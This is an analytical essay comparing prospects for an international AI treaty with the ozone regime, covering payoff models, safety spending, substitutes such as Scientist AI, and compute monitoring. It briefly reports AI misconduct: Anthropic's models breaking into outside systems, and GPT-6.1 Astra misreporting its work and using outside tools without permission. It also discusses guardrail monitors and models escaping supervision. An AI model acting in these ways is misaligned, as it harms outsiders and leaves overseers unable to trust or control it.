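When *p* is 5 percent, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both build and get −10, although both would get 0 if neither built. When *p* is 20 percent and *r* is 10 points, each state is in the position of the United States on ozone and benefits from restraint even if the other builds. When *p* is 20 percent and *r* is 5 points, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

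People who disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma are in effect disagreeing about these numbers. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes its economist Charles Jones, who calls the race between AI laboratories "a classic prisoner's dilemma". In Jones's account, each laboratory thinks that slowing down would change nothing and that it may be safer than its competitors. These beliefs imply that *r* is close to zero or even negative, so the laboratory joins the race. But this reasoning applies only if others keep going, so it does not show whether the laboratory would build if everyone else stopped.

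The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the label in its title and describes the usual case for racing, that someone will build the technology anyway and it would be worse if a rival did. Dasdan's latest version takes a more careful position than either side, holding that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma only if the payoffs meet certain conditions.

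#### Belief and trust

The example also shows how much a state must trust its rival before it should hold back. With *r* still at 5 points, a state that puts *p* at 20 percent should hold back if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that its rival will do the same. A state that puts *p* at 10 percent needs to be more than 80 percent confident in its rival. If a state puts *p* below about 9 percent, it should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will, because it would do better to take the chance to win alone.

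A state that believes more strongly in the danger can therefore hold back with less trust in the others. Inspections would help states that already want to hold back if others do, but a government that saw little danger would also need a penalty or a reward, however much it trusted the others. At a *p* of 5 percent, the penalty for building alone would have to exceed 4.5.

Both governments also have to believe in the danger. Suppose one puts *p* at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. The skeptical government builds whatever happens, and the worried one, expecting this, builds too. It joins a race it thinks has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, because it considers falling behind slightly worse. Persuading only the American or only the Chinese government might then change very little.

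The thresholds depend heavily on the stakes. If catastrophe means extinction and a government sets *L* at 1,000, restraint becomes the better choice at a *p* of about 1 percent when the rival holds back. When the rival builds and *p* is 20 percent, *r* has to exceed only 0.8 points. If *L* stays at 100 but the loss from falling behind is 30, *r* has to exceed 24 points. Two officials could agree on every probability and still disagree about the treaty because one thinks falling behind would be worse than the other does.

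### What safety is worth to one country

A government cannot base its decision on invented numbers, but Jones (2025) tries to estimate real ones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* The paper starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4 percent of its GDP to reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of $85,000. This result does not depend on altruism toward future generations, because the calculation leaves them out.

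Jones then models how much to spend on reducing AI risk. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

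Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones's main conclusion is only that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified. DT Next's *Future-proofing* puts 1 percent of U.S. GDP at about $300 billion.

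The larger recommendations are inconsistent with Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and remove a third of the risk. Someone who would pay $100,000 to remove all of the risk should pay only about $33,000 to remove a third. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes the spending look about ten times cheaper than it is. With that corrected, the main case would justify no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

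That result is only as reliable as its assumption that removing a quarter of the risk would take a whole year's GDP. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the first few billion dollars of safety research might reduce the risk far more than the model implies. A more useful question is how much a given sacrifice would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. The following figures use Jones's values for GDP and for a life, and ignore discounting.

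| Sacrifice each year for ten years | Total cost per person | Reduction in the risk of death that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | $850 | 0.0085 percentage points |
| 1% of GDP | $8,500 | 0.085 percentage points |
| 5% of GDP | $42,500 | 0.425 percentage points |
| 10% of GDP | $85,000 | 0.85 percentage points |

The median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. If that were right, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would justify giving up more than 5 percent of GDP a year for a decade. If the chance were 0.4 percent, the same proportional cut would justify giving up about half a percent a year. So Jones's approach weakens the contrast with ozone. A country that cared only about its own living citizens could have good reason to make a large sacrifice for safer AI, if it took the danger seriously and had a measure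 that worked.

But Jones's model doesn't include a rival. In the EPA's estimates, the United States could get 38 percent of the Montreal Protocol's benefits by acting alone. It might get much less from limiting its own AI, because a competitor could build the same dangerous system a few months later. The model also takes AI development as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safer, not how much AI to give up. It therefore supports funding safety research now, and possibly joining a treaty, more than it supports unilateral limits.

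In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) examines when a society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In the model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. After ten years, a country growing at that rate would be more than twice as rich as one that started level and grew at 2 percent. Jones found that if AI also reduced mortality, people might reasonably accept a fairly large risk, since they would be trading one danger of death against another. Nobody expected comparable benefits from CFCs, so a government that expects them from AI has far more to lose from limits than any government did in 1987.

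### Limits on only the most dangerous systems

A country would lose less if it could keep most of AI's benefits without building the most dangerous systems. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* allows for economic growth from sources other than AI in Jones's 2024 model, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk from AI. If hospitals and factories can get much of the improvement they want from the models they already have, the added benefit of more dangerous ones may not justify the risk.

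Scher's proposed treaty partly follows this logic. It would ban large training runs but could let companies keep running existing models and do small experiments. Nvidia could still sell chips for those purposes, and businesses could spend years finding uses for today's systems. They would lose the added benefit of more capable models, which may be large but is hard to estimate.

In the worked example, suppose permitted systems could provide 6 of the 10 units a state would gain by building alone. *V* falls to 4, and a state whose rival holds back should hold back too once *p* exceeds about 4 percent, instead of 9. More governments would then be willing to join a treaty they expected others to obey.

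Narrow limits might not reduce *D*, the loss from falling behind, at all, because the most capable systems are the ones most likely to bring a military lead. If *D* stays at 10 and *p* at 20 percent, a state would still hold back while its rival builds only if joining the race added more than 8 percentage points to the risk. Narrow limits thus reduce the economic sacrifice but do much less to address relative advantage.

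The limits may also be hard to keep narrow. Scher expects better algorithms to keep improving AI even if governments cap the computing power used for training, so the draft treaty restricts AI research too. That would affect many people who never train a large model. Permission to run existing models also depends on those models being safe. Scher believed in August 2025 that nobody had yet trained a dangerous one, and said that governments would have to set a different limit if somebody had. The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 make it less certain that existing models would remain permitted.

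On Jones's valuation, limits that cost 0.1 percent of GDP a year for a decade would need to lower each person's risk of death by only about one in 12,000 to be worthwhile. Stricter limits that cost 5 percent a year would need to lower it by about one in 235.

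## Is there a safer substitute?

How much a country gives up by accepting a limit depends partly on what it can use instead. CFCs had immediate replacements for some uses, but not for the most important ones. Yet people who doubt the ozone comparison often say that governments could restrict CFCs because replacements were ready. Hope (2014), in *Why we may never get a Montreal protocol for climate change*, writes that scientists could offer policymakers an immediate alternative.

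### How industry replaced CFCs

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are very stable, which made them safe to use at home because they didn't burn or poison people. But that stability also let them last long enough to carry chlorine into the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone. Chemists knew how to alter CFCs by replacing chlorine with hydrogen. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common refrigerant, produces HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon that mostly breaks down lower in the atmosphere. Replacing both produces HFC-32, which has no chlorine and does not deplete ozone.

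Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, notes that patents on such molecules go back to the 1930s. Manufacturers still had to find out which were toxic, how to make them cheaply in bulk, and how to redesign the machines that used them.

The American company DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity in the mid-1970s. It looked for alternatives in that decade and published a list of candidates in 1980, but manufacturers largely stopped this research around 1981. According to Dugoua, they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation, so there was no market for the substitutes.

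*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont came to favor a treaty. CFCs had become a poor business because American restrictions on spray cans had left producers with too many factories, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The replacements would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and the industry expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. Customers could afford this because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But few would pay it while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the replacements.

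DuPont also expected strict rules at home. In 1986 its scientists found that growing CFC production would deplete ozone significantly in almost every scenario they tested, and US officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. A treaty would at least bind DuPont's European competitors too. That September, the company endorsed international limits and said that alternatives could be in volume production in about five years if the incentives existed.

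In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It was relying on HFC-134a to replace them in refrigerators, but that compound still faced at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Another promising candidate had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

| Use of CFCs | Replacement | How ready it was |
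|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Pump sprays and other propellants | Cheap and available in the 1970s |
| Fast-food packaging | HCFC-22 | Already in large-scale production; US regulators approved this use in 1988 |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based cleaning, or processes that needed no cleaning | Electronics companies switched without waiting for DuPont |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a | At least five years away in 1988 |

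Dugoua tested whether the treaty led to the substitutes or followed them by counting patents and scientific articles that mention 14 candidate molecules. Both counts were low until 1987, with no growth in patents, and then both rose steeply. Compared with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 percent. Companies hiding a breakthrough would probably have filed a burst of patents as soon as governments signed, but patents increased gradually.

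This is good evidence against the view that the industry had finished the work beforehand. It is weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the increase, because scientists confirmed the cause of the ozone hole at almost the same time, which also led companies to expect stricter rules. Expecting regulation seems to have mattered more than any finished product. Dugoua concludes that governments signed because they expected substitutes to become affordable, and that each round of limits led to research that made the next round cheaper.

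Governments might not need a finished substitute for AI before they agree on a first limit. But in 1986 DuPont could name the CFC substitutes it planned to test and estimate how long the work would take. Nobody can yet do this for a safe replacement for frontier AI.

### Replacements with faults of their own

HCFCs still destroyed some ozone, and both HCFCs and HFCs warm the planet. Over a century, a ton of HFC-134a causes more than a thousand times as much warming as a ton of carbon dioxide, though CFC-12 is several times worse. In 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out HCFCs faster, which increased the need to deal with the HFCs that were replacing them.

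Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the parties to the Montreal Protocol also limit HFCs. Some officials of the UN climate convention objected because the convention already covered HFCs. The parties adopted the limits in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment, after scientists calculated that it could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

The parties to the ozone treaty could correct their first choice of substitute because the harm built up slowly and the treaty provided for regular reviews. Developers who adopted a supposedly safe kind of AI might have less time to discover a fault, and if the fault made them lose control of the system, they could not simply replace it with a better one.

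### Slower substitution in energy

Fossil fuels had no comparable replacement when climate negotiations began. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that between 2010 and 2023, the average cost of electricity from new projects fell by about 90 percent for solar farms and about 70 percent for onshore wind. Government subsidies and Chinese mass production caused much of this decline, which no treaty required.

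Cheap alternatives have not displaced fossil fuels. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 75 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990, because renewable power has mostly met new demand instead of replacing existing supply. Hope points out that transport, industry and farming have no simple like-for-like substitute. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that CFC makers sold many other chemicals and developed the substitutes, whereas many large energy companies depend almost entirely on fossil fuels.

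The question hardly arises for pandemics, because the rules do not ask countries to give up a product.

### Three candidates for AI

#### Existing models

The simplest substitute for a more powerful model is one that people already use. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could leave existing models in service. Users would keep the benefits they have now but might miss major advances in medicine.

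Of the candidate substitutes, existing AI models have the best evidence of usefulness, since they already sell. The evidence of their safety is less reassuring, given the break-ins by Anthropic's models. METR's low estimate of the risk also rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which can grow without new training if developers give them better tools or have many copies work together. A limit that only blocked new models might therefore provide less safety each year.

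#### Specialized systems

Some AI systems do one kind of scientific work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes, which helps biologists understand diseases and look for drugs. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), an essay by a researcher at the same company, describes AI breakthroughs in biology, materials science and mathematics.

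A system that only predicts protein shapes has no use for deception and no means of resisting shutdown, so it poses little risk of loss of control. If society built only specialized systems like this, it could keep some of the benefits that people most often cite when they oppose limits on AI, but it would lose the general assistants that write software, draft documents and run errands online. Specialized systems can still be misused, since a tool for designing helpful proteins may also help someone design a toxin.

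It is also unclear how much of science narrow tools can cover. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) surveys specialized models in physics, biology and earth science, but it has sections on AI agents that handle scientific workflows and on AI as a "co-scientist" too. Researchers evidently also want help with planning and reasoning. If general systems prove much better at these tasks, a country that used only narrow tools would fall behind in science as well as in office work.

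#### AI without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to build a system that understands the world but does not try to change it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) called this "Scientist AI" and proposed using it to check the actions of other AI systems and to help researchers build smarter systems safely.

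Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how its central part, the predictor, would work:

1. The developers convert text into statements about who claimed what. "This drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe", and whether the drug really is safe becomes a separate question for the system to estimate.
2. They train the system to give the probability that a statement is true, given all the evidence in a fixed collection of data.
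3. They never reward it for what happens after it answers, so it has no incentive to influence events.
4. Separate software that people can inspect decides whether to release an answer, and withholds any that the predictor considers too likely to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on a mathematical bound. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among possible predictors that are about equally accurate, and let *C* be the most by which training could multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. With invented numbers, if *R* is one in a million and *C* is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because causing a catastrophe would take many coordinated false answers, and *C* to be small because training never rewards such coordination.

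How reassuring the theorem is depends on the real values of *C* and *R*, which nobody has measured in a working system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the first step must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it. Their argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of larger systems built around the predictor.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test these assumptions. LawZero started with $40 million from donors, less than NVIDIA's data-center business now takes in per hour. In July, NVIDIA donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's November magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working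 products in 2027.

If it works, Scientist AI could keep much of the scientific benefit of AI, including forecasts, hypotheses and explanations, but it would not act for its users. They could get that ability back by asking it which action would best achieve some aim and having other software carry it out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not rule out such use. A rival state could therefore turn Scientist AI into something close to the AI agents it was meant to replace.

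Its first planned use is more as a guardrail than as a substitute. Be Giant describes it watching systems such as Claude and Gemini and blocking actions that seem too likely to cause harm. It would be like a catalytic converter, which makes a car's exhaust cleaner while the car still burns gasoline. The guardrail could be very valuable, but it would make powerful agents easier to sell, and governments would still have to decide how powerful to let them become.

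### Does the danger grow with usefulness?

A refrigerator keeps food just as cold without CFCs. Even armed forces could switch, because missile parts had to be clean but the cleaning fluid did not have to contain chlorine. One US center that repaired military guidance systems had used more than two million pounds of CFC-based solvents a year, on parts where a tiny residue could spoil a missile's aim. *Case Studies of Successful CFC Elimination* lists it among the organizations that found other methods.

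Frontier AI looks different because the abilities customers want could also make a system hard to control. A business wants an agent that can finish a long task alone, work around obstacles and use other software. An army wants one that keeps working while an enemy tries to stop it. A system that pursued the wrong aim could use those abilities against its operators.

But to pose this danger, a system must be inclined to act against its operators' intentions as well as able to, and no ordinary customer wants that inclination. Ability and inclination can apparently change independently, since Anthropic's newer models behaved better in tests than Mythos 5 did. Danger therefore doesn't necessarily grow with usefulness. But a more capable model could do more damage through any remaining fault, so developers would have to make models much more reliable as they became more capable just to keep the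 overall risk from rising.

CFCs also had this problem, because the stability that made them useful also made them dangerous. Chemists had to find molecules that were stable in a machine but broke down in the atmosphere, or that contained no chlorine. They could measure both properties more reliably than AI researchers can now measure a model's behavior.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the demand for reliability

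Some people expect the market to solve much of this problem, because customers pay for AI that does what they ask. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model did not quite meet the bar for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

According to Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

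This partly supports the reply. A company gave up, at least for a while, a more capable product because it was less trustworthy. Both faults would have annoyed customers, since someone who uses an agent to edit a program does not want it to misreport the result or call on an outside service without permission. CFC makers had no such motive, because a refrigerator with an ozone-safe coolant worked no better for its owner.

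The case also shows that a more capable model can be less reliable, in line with the skeptics' claim. OpenAI did not accept a lasting limit. Zeff reports that the company decided to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Customers also pay only for safety they notice. They will complain about an agent that lies every day, but they may never see a fault that appears once in a million tasks, or only when a model has a real chance to escape supervision. Much of the harm could fall on other people, as it did when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. Buyers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers, which is also why CFC substitutes had no market before 1987.

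### Who would gain from limits?

No AI company is clearly in the position DuPont was in when it allied with environmentalists, forming what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". DuPont earned little from its old product, was well placed to sell the replacement, and expected strict rules at home that might not apply to its foreign rivals.

A cap on new models would spare the leading developers the cost of training the next one, but competitors could still reach the cap. Once several companies sold equally capable models, they would compete mainly on price, and frontier AI would become the kind of low-profit commodity that DuPont wanted to leave behind. This would be especially hard for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have few other products. Google could bear it more easily because it has a large advertising business and makes specialized scientific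 systems, but it has also invested heavily in frontier models.

Chipmakers would gain from only some kinds of limits on AI. Scientist AI also needs powerful chips, so NVIDIA can support it without hurting sales, but a cap on computing power would directly reduce those sales. Companies that sell monitoring or guardrails would benefit from strict safety requirements, though a complete halt to new models might shrink their market too.

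The third part of DuPont's position would be the easiest to reproduce. If American developers came to expect firm limits at home, they would have a reason to demand that Chinese competitors face the same limits. DuPont had learned this from the restrictions on spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe say American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market because of those restrictions, while European companies kept selling.

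DuPont backed the ozone treaty because it expected to do better with it than without it, though a profit was not guaranteed. Electronics companies then switched to water-based cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from selling scarce CFCs and restricted the HCFCs that DuPont had hoped to sell for years. An AI developer with a tested, safer design might make the same bet, but so far none has such a design to sell.

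## Can outsiders check who complies?

A company that gives up a profitable product wants to know that its competitors have given it up too, and governments want the same assurance about rival states. Scientists can provide much of that assurance for CFCs by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that someone was probably making a banned CFC on a large scale, although governments had declared making almost none for years.

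### The CFC-11 case

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production was close to zero from 2006. Foam in old buildings still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but shrink each year.

They can estimate those emissions without asking anyone. CFC-11 has no significant natural source, and it survives in the air for more than 50 years on average, long enough to spread around the world. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a roughly known share of it each year. Therefore:

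emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

The atmosphere destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year in the 2000s, but the amount in the air fell by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions must have added about 50,000 tonnes a year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements that the US agency NOAA makes at remote sites. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast afterwards. Using their simplest model, they estimated that emissions rose by about a quarter, from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016.

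Unusual winds could also have slowed the decline by changing how much CFC-11 reached the part of the stratosphere where sunlight destroys it. When researchers simulated the actual weather, they found that winds could explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not the rest. Two other observations suggested a new source. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 percent, consistent with higher emissions in the north. And autumn air samples in Hawaii that contained other industrial gases from eastern Asia also contained extra CFC-11, which they had not before 2013.

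Old foam was an unlikely explanation. The share of its CFC-11 that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years, and emissions were falling in the United States, an early user of CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues concluded that unreported new production was the most likely cause.

Hawaii is too far from Asia for its samples to identify a source precisely. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, therefore used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations spike when polluted air blows in from a nearby region. Researchers use weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then look for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces the spikes. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the scientists' own account in Dialogue Earth, puts the increase from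 eastern China at around 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. That was roughly half of the global increase, and nobody could locate the rest because much of the world has no station close enough.

Investigators had meanwhile visited the factories. In June, UNEP (2018) reported that the Environmental Investigation Agency (a campaign group) and the New York Times had separately linked the CFC-11 emissions to eight factories in China. More than 85 percent of the foam companies the group surveyed confirmed using CFC-11.

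### China's response, and the fall in emissions

Chinese inspectors found far less. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives the government's own account. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies, tested products from 394 of them, and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan (roughly $200,000) for using CFC-11. Officials also demolished two secret CFC-11 factories in July 2018, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop, and found a third in May 2019.

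The three raids turned up about 43 tonnes of CFC-11, less than 1 percent of the yearly increase the scientists had traced to eastern China. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, May 2019) reported an industry association's view that large-scale use of CFC-11 was impossible, because sales of legal foaming agents matched the country's output of foam. The same article included a statement welcoming foreign monitoring but citing "great uncertainty" about the size and location of the emissions.

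The Chinese government nevertheless tightened its controls. Carbon tetrachloride is the main raw material for CFC-11, so the government sent teams to all 16 companies that produce it as a by-product and required them to install meters. Ten chemical makers set up a hotline with rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for informants. The government also planned its own network of air-monitoring stations.

Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 average. Air reaching Hawaii from Asia still carried other pollutants in 2019 but no longer carried extra CFC-11. Carbon tetrachloride emissions in eastern China had dropped a year or two earlier, so some producers may have stopped before the discovery became public. Enforcement probably explains much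 of the fall, but not necessarily all.

Foreign scientists could measure the emissions without any admission from the Chinese government, because the wind carried the gas to stations in other countries. But only the Chinese authorities could raid the factories.

### Limits of measuring the air

CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2013, and the first paper reporting the rise appeared five years later. Air samples also measure only the gas that escapes, rather than all that a factory makes. Most of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into foam, which will leak for decades, so production may have been 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

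Scientists can detect that emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, exceed what known sources release, but they cannot fully trace the excess. The gas is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and under the Kigali Amendment factories should destroy it as far as practicable. The Montreal Protocol Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) estimates that all known sources released 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes in 2024, but measurements of the air imply about 14,000 tonnes. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* compares the pollution to the yearly emissions of 48 million cars.

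*Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5,600 tonnes of the 2023 emissions to eastern China, although China reported only 900 tonnes for the whole country. Northwestern Europe also emitted several times what it reported, though the amounts were much smaller. The regional estimates together cover only 43 percent of the global total. None have been made since 2019 for the United States, India, Russia, Mexico or Argentina, which also report producing the gas. Until there are more monitoring stations, nobody can say how much of the gap between estimated and reported emissions comes from broken rules and how much from uncounted sources.

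New monitoring stations require the host country's permission. According to UNEP, experts were still evaluating possible sites in November 2025, and a year later in Kigali the parties could not agree on how to set up the stations. So even the ozone regime depends on consent to identify which country is responsible.

### Carbon dioxide and COVID-19

Outsiders depend much more on governments to check carbon dioxide emissions. Countries mostly calculate these emissions from the fuel they burn, and foreign reviewers check the method and the arithmetic. Measuring the air helps less than it does for CFCs, because plants and oceans exchange about twenty times as much carbon dioxide with the atmosphere each year as fossil fuels release. Satellites can find large methane leaks and the plumes of some big power plants, but cannot yet replace a country's fuel statistics.

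China's coal figures show how hard it can be for outsiders to check a country's emissions. In 2012 the geographer Dabo Guan and colleagues reported that China's provincial energy statistics for 2010 implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than its national statistics. Both sets were official, and outsiders had no independent way to tell which was more accurate. In 2015 China's statistics office, using a new economic census, raised its figures for coal use in some years by as much as 17 percent. Other researchers tested coal from Chinese mines and found that it contained less carbon than was usually assumed, which lowered emissions estimates. Such errors can be accidental, but correcting these required records and coal samples from China.

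Disease also crosses borders, so outsiders can learn about an outbreak without a government's help. On 17 January 2020, when China had confirmed 41 cases of the new coronavirus in Wuhan, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 1,700 people there had already fallen ill. They worked backward from three infected travelers in Thailand and Japan and the number of people who flew out of Wuhan, much as Rigby and colleagues worked backward from spikes in air measurements. Because they had only three cases to work from, their range was wide, from about 400 to 4,500.

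China delayed or withheld other evidence. The Associated Press reported that three government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it. In 2021, a WHO-led team asked for the raw data on 174 early patients and received only a summary. In June 2025, WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to a natural spillover from animals. But the group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China, after five years of foreign pressure, still had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of animals in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety in the city's laboratories.

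### What AI development leaves in plain sight

Training an AI model releases no distinctive gas, but it requires specialized chips and electricity, and a large enough run requires a building that satellites can see. The rough estimates below show how much visibility depends on the size of the run. They assume 100 days of training on H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, with each chip performing 10^15 useful operations a second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

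| Training run (FLOP) | H100 chips needed | Power | US homes that use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1 | 1.6 kilowatts | 1 |
| 10^24 | 120 | 160 kilowatts | 130 |
| 10^26 | 12,000 | 16 megawatts | 13,000 |
| 10^27 | 120,000 | 160 megawatts | 130,000 |

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

A 160-megawatt data center is hard to hide because it needs a substation and long rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest AI data centers from satellite images and public permits, and governments with spy satellites can presumably do better. But the 120 chips needed for a training run of 10^24 FLOP would fit in an ordinary office building, and newer chips need less power for the same work.

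Chips are easiest to count when they are new. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most advanced AI chips, and it buys its most important machines from a single Dutch supplier, so inspectors could track output from a small number of factories. Chips already in circulation would be harder to track. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If a government trying to stop the smuggling faces that much uncertainty, inspectors could not assume they had found every chip.

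### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues depends on finding them. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Post-training, in which developers train an existing model further, would be capped at 10^23 FLOP.

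Satellites cannot detect training runs of this size, so the draft regulates the hardware. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, data on power use, informants and short-notice inspections to look for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

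On the assumptions above, 16 chips would take two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A single hidden cluster below the limit would therefore pose little immediate danger. But the same cluster could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so developers could easily evade the rule that such runs need approval.

#### Better algorithms

The two years that 16 chips would need to train a 10^24 FLOP model today would soon shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years the same number of chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days, and after four years in nine days.

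*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the computing limits. The panel could lower them whenever a model matched an earlier one's test results with less computing. This would keep the limits up to date, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous, and that no tolerable inspection system could last more than a few years if this trend continued, so they also want to restrict research.

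A looser limit on hardware would be easier to check but would control less. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals that single out clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, and training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. But a cluster just below the hardware threshold could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day, so outsiders who knew only that the cluster was legal would know almost nothing about whether its training runs complied.

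#### Training spread across sites

Developers can also split a training run across several sites. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model over the internet, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. The run took 42 days and used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft agreement would have required approval for this run, but each group of chips was only half the size that would have to be housed in a monitored facility.

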